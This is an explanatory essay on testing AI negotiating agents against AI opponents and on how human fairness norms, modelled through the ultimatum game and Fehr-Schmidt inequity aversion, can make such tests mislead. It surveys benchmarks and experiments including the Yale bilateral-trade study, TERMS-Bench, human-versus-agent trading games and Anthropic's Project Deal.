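# Testing AI negotiators against AI opponents, and the human fairness norms such tests can miss

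## Rejected offers and how AI negotiators are tested

An AI negotiator is a program that bargains over a price or contract on behalf of a person or firm. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with instructions that state what to buy or sell and the worst terms the program may accept. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes two examples already in use. Walmart has used agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and an agent named FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

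Researchers mostly measure how well an AI negotiator bargains by having it bargain with another AI system. This costs little and yields thousands of negotiations, where a study with people might yield a few hundred. But people often refuse deals they think are unfair, even when accepting would leave them better off, and how often they do so differs between societies. A system's score against other AI systems may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would bargain with people. The simplest experiment for studying such refusals is the ultimatum game.

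### The ultimatum game

Two players have 100 dollars to divide. One of them, the proposer, offers an amount to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, so an offer of 20 dollars leaves the proposer with 80. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. There is no counter-offer or second round.

To predict what purely self-interested players will do, game theorists start from the last move. A responder who cares only about her own money takes 20 dollars over nothing, and would take a single dollar for the same reason. A proposer who foresees this offers one dollar and keeps 99. This outcome is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is the best available at every point where that player has to move, including points the game may never reach. The responder could announce beforehand that she will refuse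 anything under 40 dollars, but under these assumptions the threat isn't credible, because once she is offered one dollar, refusing it costs her a dollar and gains her nothing.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, were the first to test this with real players, using sums between 4 and 10 Deutschmarks. Falk summarises the results in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, a set of lecture notes. In the first session, the average offer was 37 percent of the sum, and the most common offer was an equal split, which 7 of 21 proposers made. A week later, when the players had experience of the game, the average fell to 32 percent and only 2 of 21 proposers offered half. Responders rejected 5 of those 21 offers. With experience, proposers moved slightly towards the prediction but stayed far from it, and the rejections showed why offering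 even less would have been risky.

Later experiments have found the same pattern, which matters because 21 pairs playing for small sums would be weak evidence alone. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 percent and a rejection rate of 16 percent. The rejection rate is low partly because proposers seldom make the offers that people refuse. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) summarize the literature as showing that responders often reject offers below 20 percent of the total. They also describe the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse. Proposers typically give less in that game, which suggests that some of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game is caution about rejection.

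Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer rejections when there was more money to divide. Andersen and colleagues (2011), whose experiment Polachek and colleagues describe, ran the game with 916 participants in villages in Northeast India, for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to reject a low one. The instructions contained wording meant to draw out low offers, which may have made accepting them seem expected. Even so, a person who refuses 20 dollars out of 100 would not necessarily refuse 20,000 out of 100,000.

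### What a rejection costs, and how to measure the threshold

A responder who rejects an offer of 20 dollars out of 100 gives up 20 dollars to keep the proposer from getting 80. Economists call this costly punishment, which means accepting a loss to make someone who broke a norm worse off. When the players are anonymous and play only once, the responder cannot recover the money by building a reputation for toughness.

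When a responder rejects a 20-dollar offer, the proposer loses four dollars for each dollar the responder gives up. At 40 dollars, the proposer loses only 1.50 for each dollar. Rejecting a nearly fair offer therefore costs the responder more and the proposer less, which is consistent with the finding that rejections fall as the offered share rises.

The refusal alone does not show why the responder refused. One responder may want to punish the proposer, and another may just hate getting a quarter of what the proposer gets, but the proposer loses 80 dollars in both cases.

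Ordinary play is an inefficient way to learn the lowest offer people will accept, because each responder answers a single offer and most offers are easy to accept. Many experimenters instead use the strategy method, which asks each responder, before any offer arrives, whether she would accept each possible amount. Her answer for the amount the proposer actually offers decides the outcome, so she has a reason to answer truthfully. A responder who rejects 10 and 20 dollars but accepts 30 or more has a minimum acceptable offer of 30 dollars, measured in steps of 10 dollars.

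Putting many responders together gives an acceptance curve, the share of a population that accepts each possible offer. A proposer who knew the curve could work out the income-maximizing offer by multiplying what she keeps by the chance of acceptance:

average earnings = (100 − offer) × share of responders who accept that offer

Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept under the strategy method than when they faced a real offer, so a curve measured with that method may overstate how often people would refuse in live bargaining.

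### A formula for the responder's threshold

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of inequity aversion, which has become a standard way to put numbers on this behaviour. A player in their model cares about her own money and also dislikes unequal outcomes, more so when she is the one behind. If she receives x and the other player receives y, her utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

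The parameter α measures how much a player minds having less than the other player, and β measures how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. If both are zero, the player is self-interested, as the textbook prediction assumes.

Now let the sum be 1 and the responder's share be s, with s below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. The β term drops out, and accepting is worth

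U(accept) = s − α(1 − 2s)

Rejecting gives both players zero. Nobody is ahead, so U(reject) = 0. The responder therefore rejects when s − α(1 − 2s) < 0. Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2α) < α, or

reject when s < α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25 percent. With α = 1 it is 1/3, or about 33 percent. When α = 0.5, an offer of 20 percent is worth 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1 to the responder, so she refuses it. An offer of 30 percent is worth 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so she accepts it. An experimenter who has measured a minimum acceptable share m with the strategy method can also calculate α as m/(1 − 2m). For example, someone whose minimum is 40 percent has an α of 2.

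The model fails to match observed behavior in at least two ways. The threshold never exceeds one half, however large α becomes, and the model's responder always accepts a hyperfair offer, meaning more than half the sum, but people in some gift-giving societies reject such offers too. The threshold is also a fixed share whatever the stakes, which does not fit the results from India. The formula also doesn't depend on who or what made the offer, and this assumption needs checking when the proposer is a machine.

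For testing negotiators, what matters most is that α describes the responder. No skill on the proposer's side appears in the threshold, so the same offer can be excellent or ruinous depending on who receives it. Take ten invented responders, two with α = 0, four with α = 0.5 and four with α = 1, and compare them with ten who all have α = 0:

| Offer out of 100 dollars | Mixed group: how many accept | Mixed group: proposer's average earnings | All with α = 0: proposer's average earnings |
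|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 10 | 19.80 | 99 |
| 25 | 6 of 10 | 45 | 75 |
| 34 | 10 of 10 | 66 | 66 |

The ranking of the three offers reverses between the two groups. Anyone who tuned a proposer on the self-interested group would pick the one-dollar offer, which is the worst of the three to make to the mixed group.

AI proposers sometimes make the textbook offer. Polachek and colleagues had ten language models act as proposers, using the sums from the Indian experiment and one larger sum. The most common offer from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was one rupee, though it often offered more, and its written reasoning covered how little it could offer without being rejected. Several other models offered more than the Indian villagers had. No human or AI responder took part, so the experiment measured the offers but not what they would have earned.

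### Who sits opposite, and what counts as success

Tests of AI negotiators in 2025 and 2026 use four kinds of opponent. A model bargains with a copy of itself in self-play and with a different model in cross-play. Some tests use a scripted agent, which is a program that follows fixed rules, and a few use people.

Tests of AI negotiators use fairly similar scoring. One measure is the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. Another is the agent's share of the surplus, which is the gap between the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will take. If the buyer will pay up to $100 and the seller will take as little as $60, the surplus is $40. A price of $90 gives the buyer $10 of that, or 25 percent. Most tests also count the deals in which an agent broke its own limit and lost money.

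The last offer before a negotiation breaks down works much like an ultimatum game over that surplus, except that the two sides usually do not know each other's limits. A buyer who does not know the seller's costs cannot calculate her share of the surplus, so she has to judge fairness from the asking price, the prices of similar things, or the seller's manner.

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues helped set the pattern with NegotiationArena, a framework in which language models play ultimatum games, trade resources and haggle over prices with one another. Three of the four current tests compared below share this basic design, including one from Yale University. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported that the university's weekly news roundup on 5 December 2026 featured an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The notice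 did not name the models, but its figures match those in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, by Yale economists and co-authors (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026).

Bergemann and colleagues had each of the five models play both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 product listings, with up to ten rounds per listing. In 400 of the listings, some price would benefit both sides. In the other 200, the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so the right result was no deal.

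OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own cost, where the others opened at about twice theirs, and then lowered its price faster than any of them. It captured 77 percent of the surplus on average and still closed 95.6 percent of possible deals. The most accommodating buyer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had both the lowest share of the surplus among buyers and the lowest deal rate. Bergemann and colleagues take this as evidence against the common expectation that a negotiator who takes more of the surplus must lose more deals. All five models date from 2025 and stronger ones have followed, so the ranking now matters less than the design.

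When o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer got 11.6 percent of the surplus on average. This shows that a seller can leave this particular buyer with very little of the surplus without losing many sales. It does not show that people would have refused the same deals. A person with α = 0.5 would refuse anything below 25 percent if they could see the whole split, but the Gemini buyer could not see it, and a person in its position could not have either.

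Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew what demand would be. The models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time. In self-play, buyers took an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When flagship models from different companies met, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. A model's share therefore depends partly on its opponent, even when both are AI models, and its self-play score is a poor guide to how it will do against other opponents.

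Liang and Xu ask whether the agents serve the firm that sent them, rather than whether they bargain like people. That is reasonable in the case they have in mind, where both sides delegate to software. When the supplier is human, the two questions overlap, because every deal the supplier refuses out of annoyance reduces the firm's profit.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in a study from the software company Salesforce called *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, used self-play throughout. They had the model Qwen3 play both buyer and seller of a car, negotiating ten terms including price, delivery date and colour, and then repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. In some runs they told one side what the other cared about. Telling the seller improved the buyer's result and worsened the seller's, because sellers correctly worked out what the buyer wanted and then tended to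 concede it. A counterpart that concedes so readily is presumably easy to practise against, although the experiment was about the use of information and did not test that directly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism of model-against-model tests in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. They argue that because the opponent is a black box, no one can tell whether a good result came from the agent's skill or from a weak opponent. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, replaces the opponent with a scripted simulator. For each episode, the simulator draws a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and one of three stances (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The scripts fall into six families, which differ in how strongly the simulator reacts to the agent and how far its messages can be trusted. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 episodes.

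Zhang and colleagues break the expected result into the probability of a deal times the average gain when there is one. The same product gives the proposer's earnings in the ultimatum game. The strongest models close nearly every feasible deal, so they differ mainly in how much surplus they extract. But a responder's fairness threshold would affect the probability of a deal, and here the script determines that probability. Zhang and colleagues say that the best possible strategy they compute is best against their simulator, and they make no claim about people.

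| Test | Who sits opposite | What it scores | Did a person ever sit on the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, TERMS-Bench | Scripted simulator | Surplus, deal rate, deals that should not happen, errors in reading the opponent, rule violations | No |
| Liang and Xu, supply-chain contracts | Same model and other models | Agreement, surplus after delay, buyer's share, loss-making deals | No |
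| Cosentino and colleagues, car purchase | Same model | Deal rate, each side's result, joint welfare, distance from efficient contracts | No |
| Bergemann and colleagues, the Yale analysis | Same model and other models | Deal rate, share of surplus, broken price limits | No |

Smaller studies have similar designs. For example, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models against AI counterparts in 30 trials per condition and scored agreement and efficiency.

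The four tests in the table are also alike in that neither side's payoff includes a term for what the other side gets. In the setup of Bergemann and colleagues, a buyer's payoff is her limit minus the price, or zero if there is no deal, and the instructions give each agent its payoff formula. TERMS-Bench defines payoffs the same way. Liang and Xu give their agents formulas for profit. In the Salesforce experiments, each side has a weighted list of contract terms, and a deal only has to beat the worst contract in that side's permitted range. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, this means α = 0, with a threshold of zero, so any gain beats no gain. A language model may still refuse lopsided terms out of habits it picked up from human writing, whatever its instructions say, but the tests are not designed to make it do so.

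Some recent work includes people, but usually not as the AI's opponents. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each told an agent running on the company's model Claude what they liked to read, and the agents then traded books among themselves. The employees were human beneficiaries, people who receive what an AI negotiator earns, and none of them had to decide whether to accept another agent's terms. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the same bargaining games with 216 people and with several models, and compared the surplus within each group. The two biggest collections of negotiations also rely heavily on AI agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and *PieArena* (2026) includes 167 human sessions alongside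 its matches between models.

Studies in which people bargain directly with AI are rarer. Liang and Xu cite one by Chen and Huang (2026), who had human retailers bargain with AI suppliers. The AI suppliers reproduced many of the patterns seen when people bargain with each other, but they needed outside guidance on the lowest profit to accept before their behaviour became stable.

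## The case that AI opponents hide norm violations

An AI negotiator's score, like a proposer's earnings in the ultimatum game, is the share it keeps multiplied by the chance that the other side accepts. The negotiator controls how much it asks for, but the chance of acceptance also depends on the opponent, which in nearly all current tests is another AI system.

Suppose this AI counterpart accepts offers that many people would refuse. An agent that makes such offers will keep a large share and lose hardly any deals, so it gets a high score and looks like a strong negotiator. When it later makes the same offers to people, some of them walk away. The agent was violating a norm during the test too, but this didn't lower its score because the AI counterpart accepted the offers.

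Acceptance rates in current tests are high enough for this to be a real concern. Liang and Xu, whose models almost always reached agreement, offer their results to firms deciding whether to delegate procurement contracts to software. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (November 2026) runs a tournament in which software agents play carriers and shippers, and scores them on how often they find a match and on their average margin. Three fixed carrier programs found a match every time, but their average margins ranged from a loss of 60.9 to a gain of 68.6.

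Some direct evidence also indicates that AI counterparts settle for less than people do. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers exchanged price offers, and any price between $225,000 and $235,000 left neither side worse off. Human pairs settled at about $230,000, the midpoint. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, consistently closed at $225,000, which gave the seller none of the surplus. A buyer agent tested against such a seller would get a perfect score for its share of the surplus. But human sellers who got $230,000 might still have taken $225,000 if pressed, so this is only weak evidence about what people would refuse.

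One reply is that the offers are still in the transcript, so a tester who knows how often people reject each offer could recalculate the score. This works for a single take-it-or-leave-it offer but less well for a ten-round negotiation, because a person who disliked the opening offer would have answered differently from the AI opponent, and the agent would then have made different offers.

### A 10 percent offer in different populations

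Suppose two agents each have to divide 100 dollars with a counterpart. One always offers 10 dollars and the other always offers 50. If the counterpart is an AI that accepts every offer, the first agent earns 90 dollars and the second earns 50.

How much AI negotiators would earn from people depends on the population. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports results from the ultimatum game in 15 diverse populations. Overall, 56.5 percent of responders refused an offer of 10 percent, but the rate was under 15 percent in five populations and over 60 percent in four others.

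| Responder | Share who reject 10 dollars | Average earnings from offering 10 | Earnings from an equal split, if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI counterpart that accepts everything | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| Five populations with few rejections | under 15 percent | more than 76 | 50 |
| All populations pooled | 56.5 percent | 39 | 50 |
| Four populations with many rejections | over 60 percent | less than 36 | 50 |

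To find where the ranking changes, let r be the share of responders who reject the low offer and set the two agents' earnings equal:

90 × (1 − r) = 50, so r = 1 − 50/90 ≈ 44 percent

If fewer than 44 percent of responders reject 10 dollars, the low offer earns more. If more than 44 percent do, the equal split earns more. The pooled human rate is above this line, although it averages over very different populations and may describe none of them well. The AI counterpart therefore ranks the two agents correctly for the five tolerant populations and wrongly for the four strict ones. (The calculation assumes that everyone accepts an equal split. If 5 percent of people refused even that, the line would move up to about 47 percent.)

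A test can rank the agents wrongly even if the AI counterpart rejects some low offers. If it rejected 30 percent of the 10-dollar offers, the agent making them would still earn 63 dollars on average and come out ahead. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found some models close to the self-interested benchmark and others closer to human social preferences, so the tester's choice of model could decide which agent wins.

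The same calculation works for any offer below half:

break-even rejection rate = 1 − 50 / (100 − offer)

The break-even refusal rate is 37.5 percent for an offer of 20 dollars, 29 percent for 30 dollars and 17 percent for 40 dollars. An agent that offers 40 dollars keeps only 10 dollars more than it would from an equal split, so it loses that advantage if just over one in six responders refuses. Small errors in an AI counterpart's acceptance rate matter most for these moderately low offers, which a sensible negotiator is also most likely to make.

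### Why chess programs can train against themselves

Programs trained through self-play have beaten people at games such as chess, Go and poker. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) explains why bargaining is different. Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such games, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

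The ultimatum game is not zero-sum, because a responder who turns down 10 dollars leaves both players worse off. The guarantee for self-play in zero-sum games therefore does not apply. The proposer needs to know what this particular responder will accept, and it can't learn that by playing against copies of itself. Bakhtin and co-authors say that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone does not guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power.

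Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues had already met the problem in practice in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe and can support one another's moves. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk. The researchers trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play, and it was superhuman in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, a single agent trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed against six of those agents. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play may settle on a way of playing that does not fit with how people usually play. The human-style opponents were themselves programs, so the experiment shows a clash of playing styles, not how people would have reacted.

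### The opposite error

An agent can also give away more than people require. In the five tolerant populations, an agent that always offers half earns at least 26 dollars less per game than one that offers 10 dollars. The person the agent represents bears that loss, and the other party won't complain.

Self-play can hide this error completely. Suppose an agent offers s dollars whenever it is the proposer, plays both roles equally often, and meets copies of itself that accept. Its average earnings are

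((100 − s) + s) / 2 = 50

When an agent splits 100 dollars with a copy of itself and every offer is accepted, its average payoff across the two roles is 50 dollars whether it offers 10 or 60. A tester who looks only at that average can't tell the two offers apart. Reporting the roles separately, as Bergemann and colleagues do for buyers and sellers, reveals the difference, but it doesn't show whether the other side would have accepted less.

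Some models are excessively generous. Araujo and Uhlig found that some made hyperfair offers, and that model proposers gave up a large share of the total payoff, especially when the responder was human. Polachek and colleagues compared ten models with the human proposers in the Indian experiment. Four were consistently more generous than the humans, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the stakes. This comparison is slightly unfair to the human proposers, who were villagers, because their instructions encouraged low offers.

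Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The other five did not raise their offers in response to the risk of rejection, so if their offers suit a given population, that is mostly luck.

### Equal scores from different ways of bargaining

Qian and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard, provide the most detailed evidence that negotiators with equal scores can bargain very differently. They designed a three-player trading game that uses chips in two, three or four colours, depending on the version. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player privately draws a value between 10 cents and a dollar, so players can gain by swapping chips they value less for chips they value more.

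The players take turns proposing to swap some number of chips of one colour for some number of another, and each gets three turns. The other two decide simultaneously whether to accept, and if both do, the computer picks one of them at random. Players can see each other's past offers and how many chips each holds, but they cannot talk to each other.

The human players were 216 people in the United States, recruited online. They formed 72 groups of three, and each group played two games. Participants were paid four dollars plus whatever they had gained in one of the games. Qian and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built program they call a Bayesian agent. Every group contained only people or only one type of agent.

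The Bayesian agent starts with a range of values the other players might have and rules some out each time a player accepts or refuses an offer. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, assuming the others will accept any trade that leaves them better off. When it receives an offer, it follows the same rule, so it has α = 0 in Fehr and Schmidt's notation. A group of Bayesian agents therefore behaves like the self-interested players in the textbook prediction.

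To score a group, Qian and colleagues added up its members' gains and divided by the largest total that the group could have reached without leaving anyone worse off. These are the results for the version with three colours:

| Group | Share of the possible surplus | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59 percent | 1.04 | $1.21 |
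| GPT-4o | 62 percent | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 percent | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80 percent | 0.94 | $3.17 |

The difference between people and GPT-4o in the first column is well within chance (p = 0.525), and in the four-colour game both scored 54 percent. But the other columns show that they traded quite differently, so the scores alone are not enough to conclude that GPT-4o could stand in for a human trader. People usually asked for about as many chips as they gave. GPT-4o gave almost two for every one it asked for, and gained about a third as much as people did from each accepted trade. Other copies of GPT-4o accepted most of its proposals, while people refused each other's more often.

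The total hides this because it depends little on the price of each trade. Suppose Ann values blue chips at 20 cents, Ben values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If Ann gives Ben two blue chips for two green ones, she gains 60 cents and he gains 80. If she gives him two blue chips for one green one, she gains 10 cents and he gains $1.30. The group total is $1.40 in both cases. Generous traders can therefore score as well as hard bargainers, as long as the chips end up with the people who value them most.

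GPT-4o's generosity also hurt it in later trades. Qian and colleagues found many cases in which a model missed a better trade because an earlier one had used up the necessary chips. Some of the models' proposals would have lost money, even though their instructions were to make as much as possible and never propose a trade at a loss. A more elaborate prompt, which had the model draft several proposals and choose between them, made little difference to the group's surplus.

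The Bayesian agents, at the other extreme, asked for large gains and were often refused. They still earned the most, because each refusal used up only one turn and the responders didn't hold earlier offers against them. Qian and colleagues see no reason to expect the same result in real negotiations, especially repeated ones that depend on trust. A leaderboard that ranks agents by surplus would still put these agents first.

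It is less clear how far the human pattern reflects fairness. Players could not see each other's values, so equal numbers of chips were the only kind of equality they could check. Many participants described their aims in terms of fairness or mutual benefit. In the survey after the games, 56 responses described a collaborative strategy and 112 described maximizing profit. But swapping one for one is also an easy rule that takes little arithmetic, a possibility Qian and colleagues raise. Likewise, a person who refused a trade may have been protesting the terms or just have valued the chips differently.

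No person in the experiment received an offer from an AI system, so the results cannot show whether people would have refused the Bayesian agents' proposals more often than other Bayesian agents did, or how much people would have gained from GPT-4o's concessions. The two language models date from 2024 and may not behave like later ones. In a side test with two smaller and newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, about 90 percent of offers traded one chip for one chip, and the groups gained much less.

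### What happened when people replaced the AI opponent

A few older studies had the same agents play against AI opponents and then against people. The agents were small neural networks trained for one game, so the figures don't predict how current language models would do, but the studies do test whether the argument's central step can happen.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, built agents that negotiate in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each side has its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. The simplest agent learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. To improve on it, the researchers had an agent negotiate repeatedly with a fixed copy of the imitator and learn from its own scores. They also had agents plan by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go before choosing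 each message.

| Agent | Score against the imitator | Deals with the imitator | Score against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9 percent | 4.7 | 76.5 percent |
| With practice | 7.1 | 89.9 percent | 4.3 | 67.3 percent |
| With planning | 7.3 | 92.9 percent | 5.2 | 72.1 percent |
| With both | 8.3 | 94.4 percent | 4.6 | 57.2 percent |

The agent with both improvements was clearly the best against the imitator but came third against people. The gap between 4.6 and 4.7 is too small to mean much, but the agent had lost a lead of almost three points over the simplest agent. Most of the drop in its score came from its deal rate, which fell from 94.4 percent against the imitator to 57.2 percent against people. The points it earned when it reached a deal fell only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.0.

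Lewis and colleagues observed that people often chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent who would not compromise. The agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the model trained to imitate people than on people themselves. Since participants could not see the agent's values, they were probably reacting to this tactic more than to the size of their share. They also thought they were dealing with another person, so the result does not show how people treat an opponent they know is a machine.

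Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trace the imitator's willingness to accept bad deals to the real human dialogues it learned from. About 80 percent of those dialogues end in agreement, so a model that imitates them learns to agree whatever the terms. In one of their examples, it accepts a deal worth 0 of its 10 points. An agent that practises against such a partner never learns that asking for too much can end the negotiation.

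Chawla and colleagues trained six agents for the same game and had each negotiate with about 100 people. Some agents were trained to maximize their own points, and others to maximize Fehr and Schmidt's utility, which penalizes unequal outcomes in either direction, with α and β both set to 0.75. Among the agents that practised against the imitator, the selfish one averaged 6.96 points per completed deal and the fair one 6.32. But 20 percent of people walked away from the selfish agent, against 5 percent for the fair one. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the selfish agent averaged 5.58 and the fair agent 5.99. The differences between the agents' own scores were not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that the selfish agent's tougher demands helped it. Its human partners averaged 4.70 points, against 5.72 for the fair agent's partners.

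Two further results from this study suggest that the problem is how readily the counterpart agrees, and that a different AI counterpart might have exposed it. When two copies of the selfish agent negotiated with each other, they got stuck repeating their demands, so self-play would have revealed a failure that did not appear in tests against the imitator. The agent that Chawla and colleagues judged best with people still had the selfish reward, but it had learned to avoid breakdowns by practising against an uncompromising partner.

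Acceptance rates do not fully measure how much a hard bargainer hurts the other side. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Lanctot and colleagues had 129 people play a version of the game without conversation against five agents, for real money. An agent trained purely by self-play earned the most, averaging 6.50 points. Its human opponents averaged 5.86, compared with 6.93 when people played each other. The fairest agent averaged 5.98 points, and its human opponents averaged 7.39. Across all five agents, 526 of 547 games ended in agreement, so the deal rate alone would have given little sign that people did worse against the self-play agent.

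The same experiment shows that AI opponents are not always more forgiving than people. Li and colleagues scored the agents by the product of the two sides' average points, both in games with each other and in games with people. The most cooperative agent's score fell from 44.5 with other agents to 41.4 with people, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the habits of other agents. The self-play agent's score rose from 23.5 to 38.1, so a test between agents would have made it look like a far worse partner than it was with people.

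## The case that AI opponents are good enough

Tests on people cost much more than tests against AI, so AI opponents are good enough if adding people would seldom change a tester's conclusions, even if the AI doesn't behave exactly like a person. There are four arguments that this condition holds. Many AI negotiators will mostly meet other machines, tactics that work on machines may also work on people, agents that beat other models may beat people too, and refusals like those in the ultimatum game may be rare outside the laboratory.

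### Markets where both sides send an agent

A firm whose AI purchasing agent will bargain only with suppliers' AI sales agents should test it against AI sales agents. Testing it against people could mislead the firm by rewarding concessions that AI sales agents would not have requested.

Markets of this kind may become common. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers it plausible that dealings between agents will outnumber those that involve a person. *Agentic markets*, an economic analysis mainly about AI-assisted search, notes that language-model agents increasingly bargain as well.

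Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a trial of such a market. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco each told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The interviews took less than ten minutes. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, and the employees could not step in. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the actual goods and exchanged them.

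Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time, without telling participants how the copies differed. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. These are the estimated effects of having the stronger agent:

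| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so a gap of two or three dollars was a noticeable part of the price. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates are somewhat less reliable than the estimate for the number of deals, because the agents chose which deals to make.

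The owners barely noticed the difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents.

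If people don't object when a stronger agent gets the better of theirs, a test that leaves out human objections misses little. But the fairness ratings are weaker evidence of this than they look. Participants had agreed to honour the deals, so their ratings of finished bargains don't show which ones they would have refused. Sellers had told their lowest prices only to their own agents, so buyers had little basis for judging how the surplus was split. An average near 4 can hide complaints, since ratings of 2 and 6 average to 4, although Anthropic describes the scores as close to the middle. The participants were also colleagues trading small items in an experiment that most of them enjoyed.

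The main reply to the argument from machine markets is that every agent has an owner who can complain, overrule the agent or take the business elsewhere. Suppose a purchasing agent can get an extra $10 out of a contract with a supplier's agent, and keeping that supplier is worth $200 to the buyer over the next few years. Taking the $10 is worthwhile only if the chance that the supplier's manager reads the contract and leaves is below 10/200, or 5 percent. An AI counterpart in a test has no manager, so the agent's score includes the $10 but not the risk of losing the supplier.

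Owners can also build their own sense of fairness into their agents. Unlike the purely self-interested responder in the ultimatum game, an agent that follows orders can credibly threaten to refuse a low offer. If enough owners told their agents to refuse anything below 40 percent, a market of only AI agents would reject the same offers their owners would.

It is unclear how much such instructions change results today. One participant in Project Deal asked Claude to come across as nice, because the buyers were coworkers, and another told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Sellers who gave aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item, but Anthropic attributes almost all of that to their higher asking prices, and found no significant effect from the instructions after accounting for those prices. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less either.

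The book-trading experiment that followed, Project Swap, gave a similar result. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that it involved 201 employees. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents came out ahead by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its result by about six times as much. Some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their owner's list so that every agent could bring one home, according to the Chinese news report *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026). Although only machines were trading, whether the owners would have approved of that sacrifice is a question about people.

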